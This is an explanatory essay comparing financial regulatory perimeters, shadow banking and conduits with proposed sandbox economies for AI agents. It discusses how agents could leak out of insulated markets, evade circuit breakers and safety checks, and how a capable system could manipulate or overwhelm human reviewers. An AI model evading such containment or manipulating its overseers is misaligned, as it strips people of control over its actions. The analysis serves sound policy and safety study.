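# How AI agent sandboxes differ from financial regulatory perimeters, and which lessons from shadow banking and offshore finance carry over

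## What a regulatory perimeter and an AI agent sandbox are

A regulatory perimeter is the legal line between the activities and firms that a set of financial rules covers and those it does not. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes a general instruction and then searches, negotiates, buys or writes code with little supervision. A sandbox economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, more or less separately from the human economy. Some AI researchers propose confining trade between agents to bounded markets, so that a crash or a wave of fraud among agents does not spread to everyone else. Finance has long had boundaries too, and much business has moved outside them, to lenders that bank rules do not cover and to jurisdictions with lighter rules. That history helps the designers of agent markets only if the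 two kinds of boundary fail in similar ways.

### How a financial perimeter works

A regulatory perimeter is based on licences: the law lists activities, such as dealing in shares or advising people on which to buy, and a firm must obtain authorisation before doing any of them as a business. A regulator supervises authorised firms, which must follow its rules and can lose their licences. HM Treasury (2025) defines the UK perimeter by the activities for which a firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA enforces the perimeter, but government and Parliament set it, and the FCA can only recommend changes.

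A regulatory perimeter separates regulated activities from unregulated ones, and a single firm often does both. According to the FCA's *Perimeter report 2018/19*, the regulator has weaker powers over the things an authorised firm does that need no licence. Small differences of form can decide whether an activity falls inside. A business loan of £20,000 is inside the UK perimeter if the borrower is a sole trader, but outside if the borrower is a limited company. In its perimeter report of March 2026, the FCA notes that someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude what to do with her savings is not getting regulated advice and has no ombudsman to turn to if the answer is bad. A language model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice is probably inside the perimeter.

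Changing the regulatory perimeter can take years. The FCA first raised cryptoassets as a perimeter issue in June 2019, but the Treasury did not make the legal instrument creating seven regulated cryptoasset activities until 4 February 2026. Some proposed changes never happen. In 2018 the UK competition authority recommended that the FCA supervise investment consultants, who steer the decisions of large asset owners, but the government dropped the idea in May 2025. AI has now reopened the question of where the perimeter should be. The first priority recommendation in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published in July 2026, is to secure and adapt the perimeter. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the regulator to review the perimeter within three to six months. *The Mills Review* raises the concern that harm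 shifts from the single firm towards the whole system once AI acts instead of recommending, which is hard to address under a regime that licenses firms one at a time.

*The Perimeter of Financial Regulation*, an IMF staff note by Zanforlin, Tower and colleagues (2009), traces the G20's call for a review of the perimeter to concern that prudential rules, which are meant to keep firms solvent, had covered too little. Much of what the rules left out was shadow banking, which is bank-like lending funded by short-term borrowing and done outside bank regulation. In a money market fund, for example, savers put in cash that they can withdraw at short notice, and the fund lends it to companies, banks and governments for weeks or months. To savers this looks like a deposit, but the fund has no banking licence, so it doesn't have to hold capital as a bank must, and deposit insurance doesn't cover it.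 If many savers want their cash on the same day, the fund faces the same kind of run that a bank would.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, measures the sector every year. The relevant figure for shadow banking covers entities whose lending may pose bank-like risks. FSB (2025) puts it at $76.3 trillion, up 12% in a year when banking grew by 4.7%. The broader figure for nonbank finance, $256.8 trillion or 51% of global financial assets in 2024, includes pension funds and insurers, so it is a poor measure of shadow banking. The FSB attributes the expansion of nonbank finance to investors' appetite for risk, rising asset prices and lower interest rates, so the growth does not prove that bank rules drove business out of banks.

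Offshore finance means holding or booking assets in a jurisdiction chosen for its lighter tax, disclosure or regulation. For example, a dentist might set up a company in a tax haven to own her shares. She still lives in the same house and the shares still trade on the same exchange, but the ownership record now shows the company's name and address, so her own tax office can less easily see what she owns. Licensing has a cross-border gap too. Under the UK's Overseas Persons Exclusion, a firm abroad can carry on certain regulated activities without authorisation. The FCA generally has no visibility of such firms, even those that aim a core part of their business at the UK. A firm can use the exclusion without having moved abroad to avoid regulation.

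### The sandbox economy

The term comes from *Virtual Agent Economies*, a September 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It classifies agent economies by their origin and their permeability, meaning how far events inside can affect the outside, and the reverse. Somebody may build an agent economy intentionally, for instance to experiment safely, or it may arise spontaneously as people and firms adopt agents. The two dimensions are independent, so a spontaneous economy could in principle be fairly well sealed, say because agents and humans find it hard to transact with each other. If a sandbox is both spontaneous and fully permeable, agents are simply taking part in the existing economy. Tomašev and colleagues still call this a "sandbox", even though it has no walls, mainly to contrast it with the outcomes they would prefer.

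An example from Tomašev and colleagues shows why a sandbox is hard to seal. Two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One gives way, and the other compensates it in a currency that only agents use, which it can spend later on another errand for its user. So far everything has stayed inside the sandbox, but the accommodation is real and its owner wants ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because agents have to deal with humans and conventional businesses. The agent currency therefore has to be exchanged for ordinary money somewhere, and that exchange is an exit point, a place where value can pass from the agent economy to the human one. They would put human oversight there, and they count the separate currency as partial insulation. They add that insulation depends on how much of all economic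 activity runs through the sandbox. A wall around half of all trade would protect the rest of the economy much less than a wall around a small market.

They have in mind a danger like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off or worsened a sudden collapse in US share prices. In a permeable agent economy, a comparable failure could reach ordinary markets before any human reacted. They argue that, on the present course, a vast and probably permeable agent economy will emerge by accident, because firms are already deploying agents and shared technical standards let agents from different makers work together. No single actor controls permeability, which results from everyone's choices, so reducing it means solving a collective action problem. Yet the same paper calls permeability "the critical and controllable design variable". Both statements can be true only if platforms, payment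 firms and governments act together, and getting them to do so is most of the difficulty of containment.

A December 2025 follow-up, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), proposes a more detailed design. It focuses less on market crashes than on the possibility that many agents of limited ability, trading skills with one another, could together reach general intelligence without anyone noticing. The first element of the proposed market design is insulation, which separates the agent market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents get outside data only through vetted gateways, and a human verifies outputs such as payments, messages or running code before they affect the world. Firewalls also divide the market into compartments, so that, for example, an agent licensed to run code cannot directly call one that handles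 data. To enter the market, an agent needs a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner.

Tomašev and colleagues concede that a fully insulated market would lose its economic realism, so they settle for a permeable sandbox in which designers define, monitor and gate every channel in and out. The market is useful because it can affect the real world, but any channel that allows this could also let a dangerous capability escape or start a cascade. They call this the leakage problem. Human review may also fail, because a capable system could manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests.

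A perimeter and an insulated market therefore have opposite defaults. A firm may do anything that isn't on the list of regulated activities without a licence, and a bank inside the perimeter may lend to a fund outside it. The perimeter determines where rules apply but does little by itself to stop losses from crossing it. In an insulated market, nothing crosses the boundary except through an approved channel. Agents can get around this by sending something harmful through an approved channel, or people can take their agents to a market that isn't insulated. Only the second closely resembles the growth of shadow banking.

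### Two other meanings of "sandbox"

Financial regulators also use "sandbox" for a trial scheme that gives a firm temporary permission to test a new product on a limited scale under supervision. Tomašev and colleagues use the word this way too when they recommend "regulatory sandboxes" for pilot agent economies, such as one that manages a university campus's energy grid. A sandbox economy might start inside a regulatory sandbox.

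In computer security, a sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps a program away from the rest of a machine or network. In the December design, each agent also runs in its own sandbox of this kind within the larger market, though Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a single agent can be fully contained. Even if these technical controls all hold, authorised payments can still spread problems from the agent economy to the outside.

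### Who runs the agents, and for whom

Accounts of who could enforce a boundary involve two roles, the operator and the principal. The operator is the company that runs the platform, the model or the computers on which agents act. The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses "principal" for anyone who deploys an agent, including a platform that deploys one to deal with its customers, so one company can hold both roles. The paper contrasts "bring-your-own" agents, which carry a user's instructions and data from site to site, with "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform provides and which may steer the user towards the platform's interests. If an operator that provides bowling-shoe agents also enforced the boundary, it would be policing a market in which it trades.

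### Six claimed differences

Six differences between agents and financial firms come up in arguments about containment.

| Claimed difference | Claimed effect on containment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few large operators | Easier | A rule need bind only a handful of companies |
| Control of compute | Easier | Agents need processors, and whoever runs the processors can ration them or switch them off |
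| Full logs | Easier | Digital trade can leave a complete record for investigators |
| Tireless optimizing agents | Harder | An agent can go on probing a rule for little more than the cost of computing time |
| Instant movement between platforms | Harder | An agent shut out of one market can resume in another at once |
| No physical border | Harder | There is no frontier at which to stop and inspect anything |

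None of these is settled fact. Shahidi and colleagues expect concentration among agent providers to mirror that among makers of the underlying models if providers turn out to need their own models. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that some developers already release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Full logs are so far only a specification in the December design, which calls for a tamper-proof ledger of transactions and decisions. But in *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues also observe that perhaps nobody can see the state of the whole system when many users and organisations control the agents.

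The evidence on the other side is no firmer. Agents have no dislike of work, as Hadfield and Koh put it, and they can persist through repeated failure far more easily than people can. But compute replaces time as their limit, as Shahidi and colleagues note, so tirelessness and control of compute are partly the same issue, because an operator that rations processors also limits persistence. Hadfield and Koh also stress that nobody can be sure what a given agent is optimizing. Agents can move quickly only if platforms admit outside agents, which they may refuse to do. The missing physical border is the least convincing of the six differences, since the dentist's shares did not cross one either.

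### When a lesson from finance applies

Whether a lesson from finance applies to agents depends on whether the mechanism that made the financial boundary fail is present among agents, whether its costs and speeds are similar, and whether the remedy that worked in finance has a counterpart. The best-known mechanism is the economist Charles Goodhart's boundary problem, in which rules that constrain firms push business to those just outside the rules. Even if this problem is fully present among agents, the financial record could mislead, because agents may relocate in seconds, whereas a bank needed months and a remedy took years. Counterparts to the remedies are mostly still proposals. Hadfield and Koh suggest licences for agents and approved platforms for their transactions, both familiar from finance, and note that the identity and registration systems such rules require do not yet exist for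 agents.

No mature sandbox economy exists to observe. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework concerns a future network, not today's agents, and Hadfield and Koh find few evaluations of how agents perform in multi-agent settings. The evidence is therefore indirect. Theory can explain why a rule moves business across a regulatory line, and under which assumptions, but it can't predict how much will move. Bank and tax-haven data do provide amounts, but for people and firms that need lawyers and work office hours. Digital economies with complete transaction records come closest to the full logs that sandboxes promise, and they show what operators caught using those records, though many of the participants were people.

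Experiments with AI agents can isolate a behaviour, but in a setting the experimenter invented. Measurements of deployed systems describe real use, though at volumes far below those in the proposals. An incident report shows that something can happen, but not how often, and the company whose system failed often writes it. Financial crises show what governments do to a boundary once losses beyond it threaten everyone else, but there have been few large ones, and each started in a different place.

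## Why regulation pushes activity across a boundary, in theory

A rule creates a boundary problem only if it works, because an ineffective rule gives firms no reason to leave. Goodhart (2008) made this argument in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* during the financial crisis. He thought the problem also threatened his own proposal, made with Avinash Persaud, that banks hold more capital in booms than in slumps. If the argument holds for AI agents, strict rules will drive trade out of a sandbox economy.

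### From lower returns to a run

*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett, Goodhart and colleagues, 2009) sets out the argument at length in an appendix. When a rule stops a bank from doing what it would most like to do, such as lending more against the same capital, the bank's profits usually fall. Firms that the rule doesn't cover can then offer a better return on something similar, and customers move their money to them. To keep its share of the business, the bank opens connected operations where the rule doesn't apply. Commercial banks did this before 2007 with conduits and structured investment vehicles (SIVs), legally separate companies that held loans and securities off the banks' balance sheets.

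Business outside the regulatory boundary grows fastest in good times. Supervisors know less about it, and the firms there may manage their risks worse than banks do. Many of them also depend on banks for payment services and back-up credit. A crisis usually hits these firms first. Their creditors move money into the protected banks, and the firms have to sell assets at whatever price they can get. The boundary therefore makes financial swings larger, because money leaves the regulated sector during booms and quickly returns in a panic.

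Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate this with the narrow bank, which may hold only safe and liquid assets. A recurring proposal would limit deposit insurance to such banks and let all other lenders fail. Nineteenth-century Britain had something close to narrow banks in the Post Office Savings Bank and the Trustee Savings Bank. But a narrow bank earns little, so it can't offer high interest or overdrafts, and most business goes to broader banks. Once enough voters have money in the broader banks, they demand and get protection. In the same way, a tightly sealed agent market that was safe but of little use would lose activity to more open ones.

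Regulators sometimes welcome activity moving outside their perimeter. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a large London office development, British bank regulators were relieved that British banks had not. A financial perimeter can succeed by protecting the few firms that must not fail, even if a lot of risky lending happens elsewhere. Success is harder for a sandbox economy because the people it should protect are outside it, and agents that leave trade directly in those people's economy.

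The rush back would also differ. Depositors move money to banks because the state backs them, and nobody has proposed a comparable guarantee for sandbox economies. Frightened users of an unsupervised agent market would more likely move into ordinary money, which would spread the shock directly to the human economy.

### The border between firms and the border between states

*Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) describes two porous borders, one between regulated firms and those with lighter rules or none, and one between states with different laws. A bank crosses the first when it shifts loans into a structured investment vehicle, perhaps without moving any staff, and the second when it books the loans at a foreign subsidiary.

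Allen and Lastra (2018), in *Border Problems II*, treat the border between states as an outgrowth of the border between regulated and unregulated firms, since a company licensed in one country is unregulated in the next. They mention press reports that Savedroid, a Frankfurt company, planned to base savings plans in another European country and sell them to Germans. They also propose a third border, between the conventional economy and cyberspace, though they concede that it too may only be a case of the border between regulated and unregulated activity. Their examples include initial coin offerings, in which young companies sold investors digital tokens instead of shares, many of them avoiding the rules on prospectuses and corporate governance. Allen and Lastra expected that non-human agents might soon act in cyberspace with legal effect, but they set the question aside as too complex.

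Agents could cross both of the older borders, the one between firms and the one between states. An agent crosses the first when it moves its trade from a supervised marketplace to an unsupervised one, even if both run on the same cloud servers. Its principal crosses the second by setting up a foreign company to own it. Neither move depends on cyberspace being a place, though the ease of moving may be new.

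### A threshold for crossing

A simple model shows why the price matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not come from Goodhart. Suppose a firm has business worth V that it could move outside a rule, and the rule costs it a share t of that value. Evasion has a running cost c, such as worse service or extra paperwork, and an expected penalty p, both again as shares of V. There is also a fixed cost F of crossing at all, for lawyers, a new company or new software. Crossing pays when

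V(t − c − p) > F

Let the rule cost 2% and evasion 0.5%.

| Fixed cost F | Expected penalty p | Gain per dollar moved, before F | Crossing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.5% | 1% | $10 million |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | 1% | $100,000 |
| $1,000 | 1.4% | 0.1% | $1 million |
| Any | 1.5% | Nothing | Never |

If agents can do most of the legal and technical work of moving, F falls, and the threshold falls in proportion. Evasion would then make sense for small companies as well as large ones. Even if F stays high, small players can still leave if an intermediary pays it once on behalf of many. If F is $100,000, for example, a thousand people who each want to move a little over $10,000 can cross together, much as a money market fund gives small savers access to markets that few could enter alone.

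When the expected penalty p reaches 1.5% of V, crossing is unprofitable at any size because no gain is left to cover the fixed cost. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught times the size of the fine, so a fine of 10% of V with a one-in-twenty chance of detection gives 0.5%. Raising the chance to three in twenty gives 1.5%, and so does tripling the fine. Cheap agents don't weaken this deterrent by lowering F, but they do if they also lower c, the running cost of evasion. With c at 0.1%, p has to reach 1.9% to stop everyone.

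The model also casts doubt on one of the remedies that Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend, which is to make rules bind only occasionally, during booms, so that avoiding them is seldom worthwhile. If the 2% cost applies one year in five, it averages 0.4%, which is less than the 1% that evasion costs in running expenses and expected penalties. A bank that has to choose permanently will therefore stay inside. But an agent that can move for $1,000 can leave when the rule starts to bind and come back afterwards, and it needs only $100,000 of business during the strict period to recover the cost of moving.

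This matters for the circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues want in agent markets. At signs of trouble, these would automatically raise transaction costs, limit how often an agent can act or, at the extreme, pause all non-essential activity. They would constrain agents only occasionally, but if another market is open and easy to reach, agents have the most reason to leave just when keeping them in the sandbox matters most.

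### Who gains when an agent leaves

When a bank moves lending into a structured investment vehicle (SIV), its shareholders and managers expect to profit. An agent has no shareholders, and it gains from crossing a boundary only in the sense that crossing helps it do what its instructions or training lead it to do. That may be enough to move activity across the boundary, even if nobody decides to evade a rule. For example, if a shopper tells her agent to find the cheapest flight, and the cheapest one is on a marketplace that skips the safety checks, the agent books it there.

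The principal benefits more obviously. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rigorous safety checks may raise an agent's computing costs and slow it down, so careless agents undercut careful ones. Some of their other proposals would add to t and widen the gap, though there is a good reason for each. They suggest a very small tax on each interaction between agents to discourage spam and brute-force haggling, but acknowledge its risks. They also suggest a fee for writing to a shared database, which would be higher the more the new data repeats what is already there.

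Speed may matter as much as price. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues expect people to want their assistants to negotiate at ever higher frequency to get better deals. A sandbox that slows negotiation to a pace humans can follow would then disadvantage every user who faces a faster counterpart elsewhere.

Operators have mixed motives. An operator that earns a fee on each trade loses money when agents leave, so it has reason to prevent them from leaving, but also to relax the rules until they choose to stay. It could also do what the banks did and open a second, lightly supervised marketplace under another name. Goodhart's premise that somebody profits from leaving therefore seems sound for principals and plausible for operators.

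### Whether there is anywhere to go

Business moves outside the regulatory boundary only if a similar enough alternative exists there. Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore advise regulators to put the boundary where customers are unlikely to switch. They would require hedge funds to set high minimum investments or lock investors in for a period, so that ordinary savers don't treat the funds like bank accounts.

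An agent that never enters a sandbox can use the existing economy's websites, payment systems and customers as a substitute. Shadow banks had to build a rival to the bank deposit, so on this premise agents look harder to contain than banks. The exceptions would be services available only through the sandbox, such as data that its owners release exclusively through a vetted gateway.

Brunnermeier and colleagues doubt that financial regulators could stop activity from moving outside the boundary by barring firms inside it from serving those outside. A foreign bank could serve them instead, or hedge funds could jointly set up their own lender. This argument assumes that activity outside stays profitable long enough to attract funding. Agents outside a sandbox would similarly need processors, models and a way to be paid. Whether a few companies can withhold these is an empirical question that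 the theory doesn't settle.

### Whom a penalty can reach

Deterrence depends on p, so someone has to bear a loss when a violation is discovered, and a fine does not deter a program. The December design ties each agent, including those created by other agents, to a legal owner, so there is a person or company to fine. It also includes a bond, which an agent would have to place in a neutral escrow account before taking on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the assets would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. This money would be available even if the owner could not be found.

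But a bond deters only those who have posted one. It ties up capital, which adds to the cost of being inside, and an agent can avoid it by staying outside. If no authority can trace such an agent's principal, p drops to zero for the person who benefits. In the model, with F at $1,000, the threshold then falls from $100,000 to about $67,000. The drop is modest because the penalty was already small. More importantly, regulators can no longer raise p enough to stop crossing altogether. They would have to penalise someone they can find, such as the platform that admits untraceable agents or the merchant that sells to them, and make that penalty larger than the profit on the trade.

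### Permeability as a collective action problem

Tomašev and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's 1973 paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* to support their point that no single actor controls permeability. The paper begins with a magazine report on why hockey players went without helmets after one of them suffered a serious head injury. The reasons included vanity, fear of ridicule and the belief that a helmet would put a player at a disadvantage. Yet according to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, players almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets when they voted in secret. A player who wears a helmet alone gives up an edge, and a rule removes that disadvantage by making everyone wear one.

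Platforms could face the same choice. Suppose ten platforms are each deciding whether to admit only insulated agents. A platform that excludes all other agents loses 2 in trade, but it makes a crash less likely, which is worth 1 to every platform. A platform that does this alone loses 2 and gains 1, so none does. If all ten did it, each would lose 2 and gain 10. But each would still be tempted to admit the other agents again, because it would gain 9 from the others' restraint and lose nothing.

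A company that owned three of the ten platforms would gain 3 and lose 2 each time it closed one, so it would close all three without any agreement. This gives some theoretical support to the claim that containment is easier with a few large operators.

However, this result depends on platforms bearing much of the damage from a crash. Hockey players vote for a helmet rule because they would suffer the head injuries themselves. If most of the losses fall on people who own no platform, each closure might be worth only 0.1 to a platform instead of 1. Closing all ten would then bring each platform a benefit of 1 at a cost of 2, and the platforms would vote against the rule. They would no longer have a coordination problem that an industry agreement could solve, so a government would have to impose insulation on them. Governments face a similar problem among themselves, since the first to act may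 lose business to other states.

### Reasons to stay inside

One objection is that a sandbox might be a better place to trade than the outside. Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge, in a note to their appendix, that regulation sometimes raises profits, either because customers trust the product more or because the rules keep competitors out.

*Shadow Banking and the Four Pillars of Traditional Financial Intermediation* (Farhi and Tirole, 2018) formally models why a bank might stay under supervision. A bank first chooses between accepting supervision and working in the shadow sector, and later it may suddenly need cash. Because the state can draw on future taxes, it can offer supervised banks emergency loans and deposit insurance that holds even in a bad year. Supervision limits the risks that banks take, which makes both promises cheaper to keep. Since a bank can always leave, this package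 has to be at least as good for it as working in the shadow sector, and the state may have to discount the insurance premium to match that alternative.

In the threshold model, such a benefit is a further share b of the value, and crossing is profitable when V(t − b − c − p) exceeds F. With the original numbers, a benefit of 1% makes crossing unprofitable at any size. This has the same effect as tripling the expected penalty, but it doesn't depend on catching anyone who crosses.

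Agent markets could offer counterparties with a verified identity and a known record, and smart contracts, which are programs that release a payment only after checking that the work meets the agreed terms. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, though they admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, goes further and claims that a market can make safety a property of the whole system instead of a cost to each participant. That could stop careless agents from undercutting careful ones inside the market, but it would do nothing about careless agents outside it. Ruan's paper is an unreviewed working paper from a foundation whose design uses its own digital token, and its case study is a design exercise.

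The trial schemes that financial regulators call sandboxes provide some evidence that a bounded regime can attract business. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) cites research that found a positive correlation between introducing such a scheme and venture investment in financial technology. This is weak evidence about agent markets, because the schemes offer free guidance to firms unsure about the law, and places where investment was already growing may have been more likely to set one up.

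The benefit of being inside also varies by principal. Someone booking a holiday wants a counterparty who will honour the deal. A fraudster wants no verified identity, so for him b is negative. Attraction could therefore keep much ordinary trade inside while doing least to keep in the trade that most needs containing. Those who leave need not all be fraudsters, though. Farhi and Tirole mention a model by the economist Guillermo Ordonez in which the banks with the best opportunities move into the shadow sector because blunt rules would stop them from pursuing those opportunities.

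A firm may also enjoy the benefits of being inside the boundary while doing business outside it. Farhi and Tirole describe how regulated banks gave credit lines to their own conduits, thereby passing state support on to unsupervised companies. They show that, under some conditions, a ring fence, meaning limits on dealings between the regulated and unregulated sectors, can help prevent this. Similarly, a principal might earn a reputation through one agent inside the sandbox and use it to win customers for another agent outside. The attraction of being inside weakens Goodhart's mechanism most where the benefits can't be used outside.

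### How much would move

Theory predicts the direction in which regulation pushes activity and some of the conditions under which that pressure disappears, but not how much activity moves. In Farhi and Tirole's basic model, all banks start out identical, so either all of them stay in the regulated sector or all of them leave.

In the threshold model, how much business moves when F falls depends on how that business is divided between large and small players. Suppose ten large firms have $20 million each that they could move, and 5,000 small ones have $200,000 each. At an F of $100,000, only the large firms cross, taking $200 million with them. If F falls to $1,000, the small firms cross too, moving another $1 billion. But if that $1 billion belongs to 20,000 people with $50,000 each, the same fall in F moves none of it unless they pool their business, because crossing at an F of $1,000 is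 only worthwhile for those with at least $100,000 to move.

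## What bank data show about activity moving to shadow banks

The threshold model gives no amounts, so the size of the response to a rule has to be estimated from data. Nonbanks held 51% of global financial assets in 2024 by the Financial Stability Board's broad measure, but that figure can't be used as the estimate. It includes pension funds and insurers, few of which would become banks if bank rules were lighter. It may also miss some evasion. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes how European banks included their conduits on their published balance sheets while most capital rules didn't count them. A tally of assets by owner could therefore treat those conduits as part of the banks.

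To estimate how much lending a rule moved to shadow banks, researchers need to compare lenders, places or loans that the rule affected to different degrees. Studies of conduits, mortgages and corporate loans each make such a comparison.

### Conduits that left the risk with the banks

A conduit typically bought loans and securities that matured in three to five years. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, which mostly matured in 30 days or less. Money market funds were the main buyers. The amount of this paper outstanding in the US market doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

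The bank behind a conduit usually promised to repay investors if the conduit couldn't sell new paper, and the wording of the promise determined how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) the bank had to hold. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay even if the conduit's assets defaulted, so it needed as much capital as for loans on its own books. Under a liquidity guarantee, it had to pay only if the assets weren't in default, and it needed little or no capital. But banks defined default by slow-moving measures such as the share of late payments, so the paper nearly always matured before the assets counted as in default, and investors got almost the same protection as under a credit guarantee.

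Acharya and colleagues used Moody's reports, which covered practically every conduit, to see which kind of guarantee each bank gave. Their sample was 126 American and European banks, most with more than $50 billion in assets. Banks with less equity per dollar of assets had more liquidity-guaranteed paper relative to their equity. An equity ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with about 10 percentage points less of this paper relative to equity, a difference equal to 40% of the average. They found no such relation for credit guarantees, which saved no capital. This suggests that weak banks used conduits to save capital, because banks that simply liked conduits as investments should have used both kinds of guarantee.

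The timing of conduits' growth also suggests regulatory arbitrage. Growth stalled in late 2001, when Enron's collapse led the US accounting standard-setter to review whether conduits belonged on balance sheets. In July 2004, US bank regulators settled on a capital charge for liquidity guarantees of one-tenth the normal charge. Commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper then grew from $500 billion that September to $900 billion in July 2007, while mortgage lenders and structured finance firms, which faced looser capital rules, had no similar increase. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital for conduit assets as for their own, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but the result is what we would expect from arbitrage.

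On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas halted withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the US central bank's benchmark rate. By December the market for conduits' paper had shrunk to $833 billion. Yet most investors who refused to renew their paper got all their money back.

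| Guarantee | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Capital the bank had to hold | Share in default by end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | $204 billion | As for its own loans | 0% |
| Liquidity | $844 billion | Little or none | 0% |
| Extendible notes (the conduit may delay repayment) | $243 billion | Little or none | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle (also has debt without a guarantee) | $104 billion | Little or none | 16.6% |

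There are no public figures for the losses on the conduits' assets. If the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, as Acharya and colleagues assume, the sponsors bore $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors about $2 billion to $5 billion. Share prices also suggest that sponsors bore most of the losses, though they don't confirm the amounts. Over the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity returned 1.1 percentage points less than shares in a similar bank with no conduits. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank with conduits almost ten times its core capital, was the first to need a bailout.

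### Capital rules or demand for safe assets

Acharya and colleagues called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for conduits in a discussion-paper version, but only "an important motive" in the published article. The economist Zoltan Pozsar offered a rival explanation based on demand from companies, fund managers and other large holders of cash, who wanted somewhere safe to keep it for short periods. He argued that deposit insurance covered only a small fraction of balances that size and Treasury bills were scarce, so shadow banks created a substitute. Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick gave a related account of repo, in which a cash holder lends for a short time against securities as collateral. They argued that the collateral protects a large institution in the way deposit insurance protects a small depositor.

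The size of the market fits this account. By July 2007, conduits' paper was the largest money market instrument in the United States, ahead of about $940 billion of Treasury bills. But demand for safe paper does not explain why banks and other sponsors used liquidity guarantees for 61% of the paper at the start of 2007 and credit guarantees for only 13%. They could have met the demand with either, since investors treated the two much alike. Even during the run, there was no statistically significant difference between them in interest rates or in how much paper conduits could sell. Demand also does not explain why Spanish and Portuguese banks stayed out of the market, since they could have sold to the same money market funds.

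A rough calculation by Acharya and colleagues suggests that conduits needed both cheap funding from money market funds, which made the business possible, and the capital rule, which determined its form. Suppose a bank must fund 8% of its assets with equity, and shareholders expect 5 percentage points more than the riskless rate. The requirement then costs 8% × 5% = 0.4% of assets a year. Two banks that reported conduit revenue separately earned about 0.1%, so with full capital they would have lost 0.3%. But if money market funds had asked for another 0.2 percentage points of interest, conduits would have lost money even without any capital.

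This also shows that a small gain per dollar can move a lot of business. At 0.1%, Citigroup's $92.7 billion of conduit paper would have earned about $93 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of legal work. In the threshold model's terms, V was so large that the fixed cost F hardly mattered.

A large agent market outside a sandbox would be similarly hard to interpret. Its users might be there to avoid the sandbox's rules or to get something unavailable inside it. Relaxing the rules would bring back only the users who were avoiding them.

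### How much of the shift in mortgages was regulation

In the US mortgage market, the rival explanation is technology. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017) defines a shadow bank as any lender that takes no deposits. Shadow banks' share of new home loans rose from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. Online lenders, whose customers can get a firm offer without talking to anyone, went from 3% to 12% of the whole market. Part of the shadow banks' rise may be recovery, since many nonbank lenders failed or were sold when investors stopped buying subprime loans in 2007.

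Buchak and colleagues compared counties by how heavily four new burdens fell on the banks active there in 2008 and how much market share shadow banks gained there by 2015.

| Burden on local banks | Extra gain in shadow bank share for one standard deviation more exposure |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding capital after the crisis | 3.4 percentage points |
| Stricter capital treatment of servicing rights (the right to collect borrowers' payments for a fee) | 1.9 points |
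| Lawsuits over mortgage lending | 2.0 points |
| Closure of a lenient supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision | 1.2 points |

The average gain was about 20 points. Two of the burdens have clear dates, and the timing of the gains matches them. In 2011, when the lenient supervisor closed, shadow banks' share began growing faster than elsewhere in counties where it had overseen much of the lending. The same happened in 2013, when regulators finalised the rule on servicing rights, in counties whose banks relied on those rights. A general difference in local economies is unlikely to explain both changes.

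Comparing counties can't give the total effect, because anything a rule did equally everywhere drops out. For that Buchak and colleagues built a model of competition between banks, online lenders and other shadow banks. It measures the burden on banks by γ, the chance that a bank is able to lend to a given customer, which they set to 1 in 2008. In later years

log γ = α(r_b − r_n) + log(s_b / s_n) + q

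where r_b and r_n are the interest rates of banks and of shadow banks that don't lend online, s_b and s_n are the market shares of a typical lender of each type, α is how much borrowers care about the rate, and q is the quality of the shadow bank's service relative to the bank's. If both types charge the same as before and a typical bank's share halves relative to its rival's, γ halves too.

If online technology had stayed at its 2008 level, the rising regulatory burden alone would have raised shadow banks' market share by about 12 percentage points. If the burden had stayed fixed instead, better technology would have raised their share by about 6 points. These estimates are the basis for the widely cited split, which attributes roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology, with the rest unexplained. An earlier version by Buchak and colleagues put the split at 55%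 and 35%.

The county results are better evidence than the split. The model holds q fixed, so it attributes to regulation any loss of bank customers that doesn't show up in interest rates or in the quality of online lending. γ would also have fallen if bank managers had simply become less willing to make mortgages after the crisis. The lawsuits also don't fit a boundary problem well, since many of them punished past conduct and did not restrict new loans.

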